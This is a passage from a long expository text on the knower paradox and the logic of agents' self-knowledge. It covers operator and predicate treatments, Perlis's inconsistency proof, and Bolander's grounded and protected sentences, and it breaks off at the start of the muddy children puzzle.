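A more serious problem arises when two speakers comment on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, set during the Watergate scandal. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Nixon's statement must have a higher level than everything Jones says about Watergate, including Jones's statement about Nixon. But Jones's statement must also have a higher level than Nixon's. Both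 can't be true, so neither man can make his statement about everything the other says on the subject.

Yet the two statements are usually harmless. Suppose Nixon has made four other statements about Watergate, two of them false, and one of Jones's other statements is false. Then Nixon's claim about Jones is false. Three of Nixon's five statements are now false, so Jones's claim is true.

A paradox arises only if all of Jones's other statements are true. In that case Nixon's claim is true exactly if Jones's claim is true, and Jones's claim is true exactly if Nixon's is the third false one. Nixon's claim is therefore true if and only if it is false. Whether the pair is paradoxical depends on facts about Watergate, but the hierarchy excludes it because of its form alone. Two agents that assess all of each other's beliefs would have the same difficulty.

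A hierarchy of languages also needs a lowest level. In Stephen Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite series states that all later ones are untrue. Suppose one of them is true. Then all later sentences are untrue, including the next one. But the next one is true, because all the sentences after it are untrue, as it states. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the series is true. But then the first sentence is true, because all later ones are untrue, which is again a contradiction. No sentence in the series refers to itself, and a hierarchy that descends forever would allow the paradox, since each sentence could belong to a language above those of all later ones.

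According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now regard explicit levels as too drastic. Ordinary speakers do not number their uses of "true" or "know", and the levels rule out harmless self-reference along with the paradoxes. Kripke's theory, which changes the logic rather than restricting self-reference, replaces the fixed levels with stages that depend on the facts.

### What the agent loses

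The two remedies restrict the six test sentences differently:

| Sentence | Plain operator | Numbered predicates |
|---|---|---|
| (1) I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | yes | yes |
| (2) I know nothing about the striped block. | only as a list of particular kinds of fact | yes, for plain facts |
| (3) Some of my beliefs are false. | no | for beliefs up to a given level |
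| (4) I have no contradictory beliefs. | one instance at a time | for beliefs up to a given level |
| (5) Everything I know is true. | one instance at a time | for knowledge up to a given level |
| (6) I do not know this sentence. | no | only with a level, and then harmless |

For (2), Bolander gives a substitute that works with an operator, provided the language has quantifiers over blocks:

K∀x(¬K On(x, striped) ∧ ¬K¬On(x, striped) ∧ ¬K On(striped, x) ∧ ¬K¬On(striped, x)).

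The robot does not know, for any block, whether that block is on or under the striped one. This clause is enough to make the robot ask where the striped block is, but it covers only position. If colour or weight became relevant, the designer would have to add further clauses.

Common knowledge, an example from Bolander's thesis, is another notion for which an operator language needs a separate operator, with its own axioms. In Andersen's tale, everybody can see that the Emperor has no clothes on, but everybody knows that everybody knows it, and knows that everybody knows that, and so on, only once a child says it aloud. Stating all this without a new operator takes infinitely many sentences of the form "agent i knows that agent j knows that … φ". If knowledge is a predicate, one sentence is enough. A computer can check whether a sentence consists of φ preceded by a string of such knowledge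 claims, so arithmetic has a formula for this relation, and the agent can use it to state that everybody knows every sentence of that kind. Common knowledge matters in practice because agents generally need it to coordinate their actions.

Names inside the scope of an operator also cause difficulty. In an example from Perlis (1988), *Languages with Self-Reference II*, John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265, and Kathy happens to have the same number. Ordinary logic lets one replace a term with any other term for the same thing, so it would follow that John believes Bill and Kathy have the same number, although he may know nothing about Kathy's. An operator language needs special rules to prevent such replacements. The problem does not arise with a predicate, because Bill's number then occurs only inside a quoted sentence.

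The possible-worlds account of the operator also has the drawback of logical omniscience, mentioned earlier. An agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including all equivalent sentences, because those consequences are true in every world where what it knows is true. An agent that knew the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win.

A3 and A4 have much the same effect on a predicate, so predicates and operators differ mainly in how a designer can avoid that effect. A designer using a predicate can drop A3 or A4, but one using an operator has to change what K means, for example by adding impossible worlds in which φ is true and ψ is not.

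### Richer operator logics

Some of these losses are specific to the simplest operator languages. In a term-modal logic, the subscript for the knower can be a variable, so ∀x K_x On(dotted, black) means that every agent knows that the dotted block is on the black one. Bolander's thesis used this sentence to argue for treating knowledge as a predicate, because a language with a separate operator for each agent can only list the agents by name, and their number may change. But the variable ranges only over agents, so the language still cannot express "everything Sue knows".

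For that, an operator logic needs variables that take the place of whole sentences. Let X range over propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds. Since X is itself like a sentence, K can attach to it, and no truth predicate is necessary:

- Bill knows everything Sue knows: ∀X(K_sue X → K_bill X)
- (3) Some of my beliefs are false: ∃X(BX ∧ ¬X)
- (4) I have no contradictory beliefs: ∀X¬(BX ∧ B¬X)
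- (5) Everything I know is true: ∀X(KX → X)

These quantifiers do not reintroduce the knower paradox. The model with two worlds has only four propositions, and no proposition X among them is equivalent to ¬KX in both worlds. If X is true in both worlds, ¬KX is false in both, and if X is false in at least one, ¬KX is true in both. Sentence (2) still cannot be stated in its original form, because a set of worlds contains no words and therefore no name "striped".

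Even if the language can express (3), the possible-worlds account of belief, together with A6 and A7, prevents an agent with consistent beliefs from believing it. An agent with perfect introspection has the same beliefs in every world it considers possible as it has in the actual one. It believes whatever is true in all those worlds, so all its beliefs are true in each of them. It therefore believes that none of its beliefs is false. If the actual world is not among those worlds, (3) is true, but the agent still can't believe it without being inconsistent.

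Richer logics also lack decidability, one of the main attractions of the operator. In propositional modal logic, a program can always determine in finite time whether a sentence follows from the axioms. A robot that uses this logic can establish that it does not know where the striped block is and be certain that the search will end. First-order logic has no such procedure, and adding K to it does not provide one.

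### Perlis's argument

Perlis questions whether the operator is safe. In his view, it avoids contradiction only because the usual modal languages cannot describe their own sentences, an ability that an agent needs to use language sensibly. For example, to understand why someone would ask it "Why did you call him 'Mr Smith' and not 'John'?", a program needs the concept of replacing one expression with another in a sentence. Perlis therefore adds names for expressions and a way to assert the result of a replacement, and shows that the operator then leads to a contradiction.

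He starts from S5, the standard modal logic of knowledge, which has A1, A4, A7 and the rule of necessitation (from any theorem φ, infer Kφ). To this he adds two things:

- A function sub, which makes replacements. From the names of a formula, an expression and a letter, it gives the name of the formula that results from putting the expression's name in place of the letter.
- A predicate True, which turns the name of a sentence back into an assertion. Since T in full is inconsistent, Perlis uses a weaker axiom, which does not give True⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for sentences with "not" directly in front of True. He had shown this axiom to be consistent in ordinary first-order logic.

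Let R(y) be the formula ¬K True(sub(y, y, 'y')). The last y is quoted, so replacing y leaves it unchanged. Replacing y with the name of R(y) gives the sentence ρ, which is ¬K True(t), where t stands for sub('R(y)', 'R(y)', 'y'). Since t names the result of this replacement, t names ρ. The construction joins a phrase to its own quotation, as Quine's English example does.

| Line | Sentence | Ground |
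|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = ⌜ρ⌝ | axiom for sub |
| 2 | True(t) ↔ ρ | axiom for True, from 1 |
| 3 | K(True(t) ↔ ρ) | necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | K True(t) ↔ Kρ | A4, from 3 |
| 5 | ρ ↔ ¬Kρ | from 4, since ρ is ¬K True(t) |
| 6 | Kρ → ρ | A1 |
| 7 | ¬Kρ | logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ρ | logic, from 5 and 7 |
| 9 | Kρ | necessitation, from 8 |

In ρ, K stands between "not" and True, so the restriction on the axiom does not apply and line 2 holds. Line 5 is a knower sentence in a language where K is an operator. Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other. The proof does not use A7, so it also applies to modal logics weaker than S5.

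The operator K cannot attach to the variable x, but it can attach to True(x), which is a formula. An operator together with a truth predicate therefore amounts to a knowledge predicate, K True(x). Without True, names and replacements would be harmless, because they would give K nothing to attach to. A defender of the operator could object that the question about Mr Smith requires only names and replacements, and that an agent can compare two wordings without a general means of asserting whatever a name stands for. But without True, the agent would lose an obvious way to express "Some of my beliefs are false" in an operator language, ∃x(B True(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), which also applies an operator to True(x).

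The proof also applies necessitation to theorems that depend on the axioms for True. If an agent reasoned with those axioms but did not count them among the things it knows, the proof would fail at line 3. Alexander and Pedersen's agent avoids contradiction in a similar way, by having A1 without A2.

Perlis has a second, shorter proof, in which the replacement is itself an operator. Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the result of putting Q in place of every occurrence of A in P except the last. For any sentence P, consider

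Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P).

The replacement changes the first two P's in the first ¬Sub(P, P, P) and leaves the third unchanged. This produces the negation of the whole formula, so the formula is equivalent to its own negation. The proof needs no names or variables, but it also doesn't use K, so the contradiction is more a problem with an unrestricted replacement operator than with knowledge.

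Perlis concludes that the operator has lost its advantage, and that one may as well use first-order logic and look for a remedy there. Bolander cites similar results by Asher and Kamp (1986) and Grim (1993), in which an operator language becomes inconsistent again once it can encode its own sentences and make substitutions in them. These results do not affect a modal language without such additions, but they show that its consistency depends on leaving them out. A designer therefore cannot extend the language freely and rely on the operator to keep it consistent.

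### Why Bolander changed to modal logic

Bolander knew of these results when he chose the predicate for his thesis, yet he later chose the operator. In his interview with MIRI, he mentions that the operator avoids paradox and requires less computation. He had also become interested in planning, where an agent has to predict how actions will change its own knowledge and that of others. Dynamic epistemic logic describes such changes, and researchers have mostly developed it for propositional modal languages. Bolander knew of only one paper on a first-order version, Barteld Kooi's *Dynamic term-modal logic*. He still considered quantification over beliefs interesting and important, but gave it up to work on planning.

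Bolander also came to think that levels of knowledge suit human reasoning. A modal sentence has a definite depth, the number of K's nested inside one another. Psychologists study this depth with false-belief tasks, such as asking a child to predict where somebody will look for an object that was moved in their absence. According to Bolander, children master knowledge about knowledge at about age 4 and the next level at about 7 or 8, and even adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth. An agent with a similar limit would fail at some puzzles that require deeper nesting, but people manage quite advanced social reasoning within it.

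This evidence supports a limit on nesting, but it is less relevant to the loss of quantification. "Some of my beliefs are false" has only one level of belief, and adults understand it without effort. Bolander left open whether agents with strong introspection will eventually need the sentences that modal logic excludes.

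## Withholding the principles from self-referential sentences

A designer can also keep K as a predicate and keep classical logic, but apply the principles of knowledge only to some sentences. Each principle is a schema, so the designer can choose a set of safe sentences and adopt only the axioms for those sentences. If neither the knower sentence β nor β → ¬Kβ is in the safe set, A1 does not give Kβ → β and A3 does not give K(β → ¬Kβ), so each half of Montague's proof lacks a premise.

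Bolander chose this remedy for his thesis because all four inconsistency theorems rely on the knower sentence, and he sees no use in letting an agent reason about it. He considers it more drastic to weaken the logic or the principles for every sentence when only a few cause trouble. It is hard to find a safe set that excludes sentences like β and little else.

### Regular sentences

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found such a set in 1988 and called its members regular sentences. In Bolander's slightly simplified definition, a formula is regular if one can build it with these rules:

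- Every atomic formula without K is regular.
- If φ and ψ are regular, so are ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and ∀xφ.
- If φ is regular, so is Kφ.

The other connectives are abbreviations, and a regular sentence is a regular formula without free variables. K¬K On(striped, white) is regular because one can build it from On(striped, white) by adding K, then ¬, then K. Kx is not regular, and neither is any formula that contains it, because the third rule puts K only in front of the code of a formula that is already regular.

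Des Rivières and Levesque proved that basic arithmetic is consistent with A1 to A4, and also with A2 to A6, when the principles are restricted to regular sentences. Montague and Thomason had proved these two combinations inconsistent without the restriction.

They proved this by translating a first-order modal logic into predicate logic. The translation also shows that the agent gains little, because every regular sentence has a counterpart in which K is an operator. Test sentences (2), (3) and (4) all contain K or B in front of a variable, so the agent can write them down but has no principle for reasoning about them. Bolander remarks that a designer who needs only regular sentences could just as well use the operator.

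A better system of codes does not change this. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, a conference paper from the same year as his thesis, uses codes in which a variable remains a variable, so a quantifier outside the quotation can bind it. "There is a number that I know to be Mike's telephone number" then becomes the regular sentence ∃x K⌜telephone(Mike) = x⌝. This removes an awkwardness found in ordinary codes but not in a first-order operator language.

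### Quantifying over a marked set of sentences

Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the theorem in 1998 to what they called RPQ formulas, short for regular formulas with propositional quantification. They add a predicate P, which is meant to pick out sentences, and allow quantifiers over knowledge as long as P restricts them. One of their examples is "The system says only what it takes to be true." In Bolander's simpler notation it becomes

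∀x(P(x) → (Utter(system, x) → K_system x)).

This sentence is not regular, because K_system applies to a variable. Morreau and Kraus proved that the same two combinations of principles are consistent for all RPQ sentences.

Bolander objects that Morreau and Kraus's axioms do not determine which sentences satisfy P. If none do, every statement of the form "for all x, if P(x), then …" is trivially true, and the new theorem follows almost immediately from the old one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can use such a statement to learn anything about a particular sentence. Bolander adds that Morreau and Kraus surely did not intend this, and that some sentences do satisfy P in the model they construct.

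In his conference paper, he removes the weakness by proving the theorem again with a model in which P picks out exactly the regular sentences. A designer can therefore add P(⌜φ⌝) as an axiom for every regular φ without causing a contradiction. The agent can then apply "The system says only what it takes to be true" to any regular sentence that the system utters.

### Graphs of reference

To find a larger safe set, Bolander first makes precise what it means for a sentence to refer to itself. He draws a graph whose points are the sentences of the agent's language, with an arrow from each sentence to those it refers to directly:

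| From | Arrows to |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ |
| ∀xφ(x) | φ(t), for every term t without variables |
| Kφ | φ |

The arrows lead from K¬K On(black, dotted) to ¬K On(black, dotted), then to K On(black, dotted), and then to On(black, dotted), where the path ends. A sentence is self-referential if a path from it leads back to it, forming a cycle in the graph.

The first three kinds of arrow lead to a sentence with fewer connectives and quantifiers, so a path of only these arrows must end. The fourth kind, from Kφ to φ, can lead to a more complicated sentence. The code of φ is a number, so Kφ is atomic however complicated φ is. A path that never ends must therefore contain infinitely many arrows of the fourth kind.

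The knower sentence lies on a cycle of four arrows. It was defined as ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → ¬Ky), which is ∀y¬(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) ∧ Ky) without the abbreviation:

| Step | Sentence | Next arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β, which is ∀y¬(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) ∧ Ky) | to the instance where y is ⌜β⌝ |
| 2 | ¬(Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝) ∧ Kβ) | from the negation to what it negates |
| 3 | Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝) ∧ Kβ | to the second part of the conjunction |
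| 4 | Kβ | from Kβ back to β |

The unrepaired sentence "I know nothing about the striped block" lies on a cycle of the same shape, with About(x, striped) in place of Diag(⌜α⌝, y).

If no path in the graph runs for ever, every sentence can have a truth value. We assign the values with a method from Kripke's theory of truth, starting with the atomic sentences without K, whose values depend on arithmetic or on the arrangement of the blocks. Each further sentence gets a value as soon as the values of the sentences it refers to determine it. For example, a conjunction is false as soon as one of its parts is false, and Kφ has the same value as φ. If some sentence never got a value, at least one of the sentences it refers to would have no value either, and the same would hold for that sentence, and so on. These sentences would form a path that runs for ever.

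In the resulting model, Kφ and φ always have the same truth value. T therefore holds, and so do A1 to A7, which follow from T.

In the full graph, some paths run forever. To restrict the principles to a safe set, Bolander deletes the arrow from Kφ to φ whenever φ is outside the set. The truth value of Kφ then does not depend on any other sentence, just like that of On(black, floor). If no path runs forever after these deletions, the principles are consistent for the safe set. For example, if β is outside the set, step 4 of the cycle has no arrow. We can then let Kβ be false, which makes β true but unknown to the agent, who is like Mr X before he follows the argument about himself.

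Logic programming researchers use similar graphs to determine whether a program's rules have a consistent interpretation. In his conference paper, Bolander translates the sentences of the agent's language into such rules, and both earlier theorems then follow from known results about logic programs.

### Grounded sentences

Bolander calls a sentence grounded if it does not contain K in front of a variable. Occurrences inside a quotation do not count, because the quoted sentence appears only as its code, which is a number. Every regular sentence is grounded. K∀xKx, "I know that I know everything", is also grounded, because its only Kx is inside the quotation, but it is not regular.

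The first main theorem of the thesis is that basic arithmetic remains consistent when all the principles, A1 to A7 and T, are added for all grounded sentences. To prove this, Bolander counts how deeply the K's in a sentence are nested, including those inside quotations. An arrow from Kφ to φ reduces this depth by one. Only an arrow from ∀xφ(x) to an instance can increase it, and only when Kx occurs in φ(x), because the code that replaces x may contain any number of K's. A path that never ends must therefore pass through sentences with Kx infinitely often. It can get from a quoted Kx to an unquoted one only through an arrow from some Kφ to an ungrounded φ. Bolander deletes exactly these arrows, so every path ends.

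In an earlier paper, *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic*, Bolander proves that T for all grounded sentences is also compatible with every consistent theory that does not contain K. So an agent whose principles cover only grounded sentences will not become inconsistent because of events in the outside world, such as somebody writing a self-referential sentence on a wall.

But the theorem's limits are odd. Let φ be the unrepaired sentence "I know nothing about the striped block". It contains Kx, so it is ungrounded. Kφ, "I know that I know nothing about the striped block", contains only the code of φ, so it is grounded. The agent may therefore reason about Kφ but not about φ.

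Bolander regards sentences such as Kφ as a significant improvement on the regular ones, but the agent can infer very little from them. Applying A1 to Kφ gives KKφ → Kφ, which lets the agent remove one of two K's. To remove the last K, it would need A1 for φ itself, and to get from Kφ to K¬K On(striped, floor), it would need A4 for φ. It has neither, so a robot with Kφ in its knowledge base cannot conclude that it does not know whether the block is on the floor.

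Arithmetic proves that the knower sentence β is equivalent to ¬Kβ, but ¬Kβ is grounded and β is not. In the model where Kβ is false and β is true, K¬Kβ is true, so the agent knows that it does not know β but does not know β itself. Under this remedy, whether a principle applies depends on how a sentence is written, so it can apply to one sentence and not to another that arithmetic proves equivalent.

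### Why one ungrounded sentence is too many

Adding a single ungrounded sentence φ to the safe set is enough to create a cycle, even if φ is a harmless sentence that would be natural to include, such as ∀x(Obj(x) → Kx), "I know every sentence without K". (Obj(x), from the repaired formula for test sentence (2), means that x is a sentence without K.) φ must contain a part ∀xψ(x) in which K applies to x. The arrows lead from φ to this part or to an instance of it, and from there to the instance where x is the code of φ. This instance contains Kφ, and because φ is in the safe set, the arrow from Kφ back to φ remains.

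The cycle arises whatever φ is about, because "for all x" covers every sentence, including φ. The cycle doesn't show that the principles are inconsistent. The liar sentence and "This sentence is true" have the same graph, a single point with an arrow to itself, but only the liar leads to a contradiction. The graph records which sentences a sentence refers to but not how, so the method can't guarantee consistency once there is a cycle.

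One could try to distinguish the two cases by negation. In the 2002 paper on restricted truth predicates, Bolander states without proof that T remains safe if it also covers sentences with Kx, provided no Kx is in the scope of "not". "I know every sentence on the wall" passes this test because it can be written as ∀x(¬OnWall(x) ∨ Kx), where only OnWall(x) is negated.

This cannot be quite right, because a negation can also stand in front of a quotation. Let φ be "I know every sentence on the wall", and let the only sentence on the wall be ¬Kφ. Both pass the test, since ¬Kφ contains no variable. Given what is on the wall, φ is equivalent to K¬Kφ. By T for ¬Kφ, K¬Kφ is equivalent to ¬Kφ, and by T for φ, ¬Kφ is equivalent to ¬φ, so φ is equivalent to its own negation.

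Bolander defines a similar class in his 2003 conference paper, but there a negation in front of Kφ also counts as a negation of everything inside φ. This excludes ¬Kφ in the example. Even with this correction, the class is of limited use for introspection, because an agent could reason about "I know something about the striped block" but not about "I know nothing about the striped block", which is the sentence that makes the robot ask its question.

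### Protected sentences

Bolander's second main theorem starts from the observation that many arrows in the graph make no difference to any truth value. Take the repaired version of test sentence (2), and call it ψ:

∀x(About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) ∧ Lit(x) → ¬Kx).

Lit(x) means that x is a simple statement or the negation of one. Since "for all x" covers every sentence, one of the arrows from ψ leads to the instance about ψ itself:

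¬(About(⌜ψ⌝, striped) ∧ Obj(⌜ψ⌝) ∧ Lit(⌜ψ⌝) ∧ Kψ).

The graph has a path from ψ to Kψ and back, so ψ is self-referential according to the graph. But arithmetic can prove that ψ contains K, so Obj(⌜ψ⌝) is false. The conjunction is then false whether or not the agent knows ψ, so the path through Kψ doesn't affect its truth value.

Bolander therefore first assigns truth values from the bottom up in the full graph, as far as possible. Some sentences on cycles get a value this way, such as the conjunction above, which is false because one of its parts is false. He then deletes all arrows from sentences that already have a value. If the remaining graph has no infinite path, the other sentences can get values too, and the two assignments together form a model.

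The theorem applies to what Bolander calls protected sentences. A sentence is protected if each K in front of a variable x stands inside a restricted generalisation,

∀x(α(x) → β(x)),

whose condition α(x) represents some set with only regular sentences in it. (β(x) here is any formula, not the knower sentence.) To represent a set means that basic arithmetic proves α(n) for every number n in the set and ¬α(n) for every other number. According to the theorem, basic arithmetic remains consistent with A1 to A7 and T for all protected sentences.

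In ψ, the conditions About, Obj and Lit together represent a set of sentences without K. All such sentences are regular, so ψ is protected. Every grounded sentence is protected too, since it has no Kx to protect. The knower sentence β has the required form, ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → ¬Ky), but it is not protected, because Diag(⌜α⌝, y) picks out only β, which is not regular.

The proof uses the number of times K occurs in front of a variable in a sentence, including inside quotations. This number is zero for a regular sentence. Suppose a path in the thinned graph goes from a protected ∀x(α(x) → β(x)) to one of its instances and then continues. If the code that replaces x belonged to a sentence outside the set, α would be provably false of it, so the instance would already have a truth value and no arrow would lead further. The code therefore belongs to a regular sentence. Substituting it removes the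 occurrences of Kx in β(x) and adds no new ones, so the number goes down. The number never goes up along the path, so it can go down only finitely often. An infinite path would have to pass through such quantifiers infinitely often, so no infinite path exists.

Arithmetic alone must settle which sentences α picks out. The sentence "I know no sentence on the wall", ∀x(OnWall(x) → ¬Kx), is therefore not protected, even if all the sentences on the wall happen to be regular. Arithmetic does not settle what is on the wall, and if this very sentence is there, the knower paradox returns. Bolander (2002) notes that T contradicts some consistent description of the world as soon as it covers a sentence of the form "Everything I know has the property A".

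The designer can avoid this by adding a formula Reg(x), "x is a regular sentence", as a condition:

∀x(Reg(x) → (OnWall(x) → ¬Kx)).

This is protected because arithmetic determines which sentences are regular. The agent can reason about "I know no regular sentence on the wall", whatever anyone writes there. With an explicit Reg(x), the programmer also doesn't have to check whether the sentences a formula α represents are all regular, which no program can determine for every α.

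### Ignorance and common knowledge

The second theorem lets an agent use the repaired sentence ψ. If Kψ is in its knowledge base, A1 gives ψ, and from ψ the agent can infer ¬K On(striped, floor), ¬K¬On(striped, floor), ¬K On(black, striped) and so on. With A3 and A4, it can also infer that it knows each of these. The robot needs these inferences to notice that it has to ask. It cannot infer ¬Kψ, the conclusion that caused the contradiction in the unrepaired version.

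The repair still needs some adjustment. Bolander's language contains equality, so "striped = striped" is a simple statement about the striped block. It is also a law of logic, so the agent knows it by A3, although ψ implies that it does not. Similarly, if the agent knows that no two blocks are each on top of the other, ∀x∀y(On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)), it can take both x and y to be the striped block and infer that the striped block is not on itself. It then knows ¬On(striped, striped), which also contradicts ψ. A designer has to exclude from ψ both equations and anything about the striped block that follows from laws about all blocks, for example by restricting ψ to statements about the striped block's position relative to other objects. Even then, if the agent knows that the black block already has another block on top, it may be able to infer that the striped block is not on the black block.

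Principle T causes a more serious difficulty. According to Bolander, an agent can consistently reason about "I do not have any knowledge about Malaysia" with any of A1 to A7 and T. With T, this fails if the agent also accepts the sentence. Either On(striped, floor) or its negation is true, and by T the agent knows whichever is true. It therefore contradicts itself if it admits ignorance of a plain fact. The theorem guarantees that the principles are consistent with each other, but not with every protected sentence the agent might accept.

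Without T, we can extend the method to allow for ignorance. We assign truth values in two possible worlds at the same time and let Kφ be true if φ is true in both. A1 to A7 then hold for all protected sentences, for the same reasons as in the earlier two-world model. If the worlds differ on every statement the adjusted ψ covers, then ψ is true in both, so the agent knows it.

An agent can express another agent's ignorance in the same way. Replacing K with K_sue and "striped" with "cool jazz" in ψ gives "Sue knows no plain fact about cool jazz". Bill can know this and look for another agent to help with his search, or he can instead know its negation, that Sue knows some plain fact about cool jazz.

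The single sentence stating that φ is common knowledge generalises over all strings of knowledge claims in front of φ. It is protected exactly when φ is regular, because putting K's in front of a regular sentence gives another regular sentence. So the agents can reason about the common knowledge that the Emperor has no clothes on. Some restriction on common knowledge is necessary, because the diagonal lemma also yields the sentence "This sentence is not common knowledge", which leads to a contradiction in the same way as the knower sentence.

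### What the agent can still conclude about itself

The table shows for which of the six test sentences the agent has principles to reason with, depending on the safe set:

| Sentence | Regular | Grounded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | yes | yes | yes |
| (2) I know nothing about the striped block. | no | only with "I know that" in front | yes, for plain facts |
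| (3) Some of my beliefs are false. | no | only with "I believe that" in front | for regular beliefs |
| (4) I have no contradictory beliefs. | no | only with "I believe that" in front | for regular beliefs |
| (5) Everything I know is true. | one instance at a time | one instance at a time | as one sentence, for regular knowledge |
| (6) I do not know this sentence. | no | only with "I know that" in front | only with "I know that" in front |

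The entries for (3) and (5) assume that True is a second predicate of the same kind as K, with T restricted in the same way. For (4), Bolander adds Reg to both variables, and the sentence becomes "I have no contradictory regular beliefs":

∀x∀y(Neg(x, y) ∧ Reg(x) ∧ Reg(y) → ¬(Bx ∧ By)).

From this, the agent can conclude that it does not believe both that the striped block is on the floor and that the block is not on the floor. It cannot use the general form of (4) to conclude that its beliefs about its beliefs are free of contradiction, because some of those beliefs are not regular.

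The division into regular and protected sentences resembles the numbered predicates K₀ and K₁. A protected sentence can generalise over regular sentences, but not over protected sentences that contain such generalisations. Here, though, the language needs only one predicate K, and a regular sentence can contain K's nested to any depth, as in "Bill knows that Sue knows that the dotted block is on the black one".

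Bolander reports that the theorem fails if we try to add a third level by letting α(x) pick out grounded sentences instead of only regular ones. The failure comes from a version of the knower paradox with one more K. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to ¬KKδ, "I do not know that I know this sentence". Kδ is grounded, because it contains only the code of δ, so δ can count as protected under the wider definition. Suppose the agent knows that it knows δ. By A1, it knows δ, and by A1 again, δ is true, so the agent does not know that it knows δ. This contradicts the supposition, so ¬KKδ holds, and so does δ. The agent can go through this argument itself with A2, A3 and A4, so it knows δ, and by A6 it knows that it knows δ, which contradicts ¬KKδ.

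Some other extension may well work, but a designer cannot program a best one. There is always a consistent set of axioms to which no further instance of the principles can be added without contradiction, but the philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1992 that no program can list the axioms of such a set. Bolander concludes that a designer should look for a safe set that is large enough for the agent's tasks.

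How much this restriction limits the agents depends on how much they have to tell each other about their knowledge. In the search for cool jazz, Ole can represent "Bill knows every regular sentence that Sue knows" and conclude that Bill knows every website address that Sue has found. But if Sue also knows that she knows no plain fact about bebop, Ole cannot conclude that Bill knows this about her, because the sentence quantifies over Sue's knowledge and is therefore not regular.

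## What self-referential sentences do for an agent

Designers restrict self-reference to get rid of the knower sentence, which an agent may not need. But a blanket ban also removes two other kinds of sentence that the agent may find useful. Some are general statements that happen to apply to themselves, such as "I have no contradictory beliefs". Others are deliberately self-referential but lead to no contradiction.

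### How deeply people reason

In his thesis, Bolander claimed only that an agent gains nothing by reasoning about knower sentences. In his 2014 interview with MIRI, he asked more broadly whether agents would lose anything without self-reference, and leaned towards no. His evidence was that people reason only a few levels deep.

Bolander numbers the levels of children's reasoning one higher than psychologists usually do, because he counts knowledge of plain facts as the first level. A child who knows where Anna thinks the ball is has reached his second level, which he puts at about age 4. Psychologists usually count only the beliefs that the child ascribes to others, so they call a test of this ability a first-order false-belief task. Bolander's third level, at age 7 or 8, corresponds to a second-order task, in which the child has to say where John thinks Anna will look. He switches to the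 psychologists' numbering when he mentions robots that pass only first-order tasks.

If people manage with so few levels, an agent might too, and a modal language makes it easy to impose such a limit. Bolander suggests that self-reference may matter more in the foundations of mathematics and in theories of truth than in the design of agents. He finds this position a little surprising because he prefers a system without explicit levels in set theory.

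Evidence about nested beliefs is no more relevant to self-reference than to quantification over beliefs. The sentence "Everything I believe is true" has only one level of belief, and it applies to itself.

### General statements that cover themselves

Perlis takes the opposite view because he thinks an agent must be able to describe its own language. For example, to state the rule that a verb becomes plural when its subject does, the agent needs variables that stand for expressions. A statement that uses such variables can easily apply to itself.

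One of Perlis's examples is the belief "I have a false belief", which is about all of the agent's beliefs, including itself. If any of the agent's other beliefs is false, this one is true. If all the others are true, it is true if and only if it is false. As with Nixon and Jones, whether there is a paradox depends on the facts.

A belief about all one's beliefs can also become false when an agent adopts it, without any paradox. As with the two things known about Malaysia, an agent with two beliefs cannot correctly add the belief that it has only two, but it can add the belief that it has at least two. Perlis concludes from such cases that an agent can at best survey everything it believed up to some earlier time. For example, "Until now I had only two beliefs" remains true after the agent adopts it.

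Looking back in this way would be enough for many statements about oneself, but not for standing rules of reasoning. An agent that believes "If I believe an implication and its premise, I believe the conclusion" should apply this rule to whatever it learns later. Perlis wants such rules to still hold after the agent adds an ordinary belief. Since the rule is an implication, it also applies to itself.

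Bolander's protected sentences partly achieve this. The agent can state the rule for all regular sentences, so the rule covers any future belief about blocks or about who knows what about them. It does not cover beliefs that are themselves general statements about the agent's beliefs. This gap is real, but narrower than Perlis's examples suggest.

### Common knowledge

An agent can use a deliberately self-referential sentence to state that φ is common knowledge. Let Eφ mean that everyone knows φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C for which

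C ↔ E(φ ∧ C),

so C amounts to "Everyone knows φ, and everyone knows this sentence." Suppose C holds. Then everyone knows φ. Everyone also knows C and can draw the same conclusion from it, so everyone knows that everyone knows φ. The argument can go on in this way to any level.

Bolander's sentence for common knowledge instead generalises over all strings of knowledge claims in front of φ. It also implies every level, but C has the advantage that if it holds, everyone knows it. Bolander's sentence implies that everyone knows each level separately, but knowledge of the general statement does not follow from this by A1 to A7. But his safe sets exclude C, because the diagonal lemma builds C with K in front of a variable that stands for C itself.

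*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* objects to levels partly because they cripple reasoning with sentences like C. It also addresses the worry that several different sentences might satisfy the equivalence. Suppose that D also satisfies it, so D ↔ E(φ ∧ D), and that C → D is provable. The *untyped solution* has an axiom by which everyone knows whatever its basic theory of belief proves, so everyone knows C → D. Anyone who knows φ and C then also knows φ and D, so C implies D. This argument can be formalized in the theory, which therefore proves "If there is a proof of C → D, then C → D." By Löb's theorem, it proves C → D. The same argument gives D → C, so the two sentences are equivalent.

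The result depends on the basic theory not assuming that beliefs are true. If we add A1, the sentence 0 = 1 also satisfies the equivalence, because nobody can know that 0 = 1 and so both sides are false. A self-referential definition of common knowledge therefore has to specify which solution it refers to.

### Three muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows what common knowledge adds to what everyone knows. Ann, Ben and Cara all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anybody knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer at the same moment. Nobody knows the first two times he asks, but all three know the third time.

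The father has told them something that each of them could already see. To find out what has changed, we can follow what Ann could not rule out before he spoke:

| Situation | Who is muddy |
|---|---|
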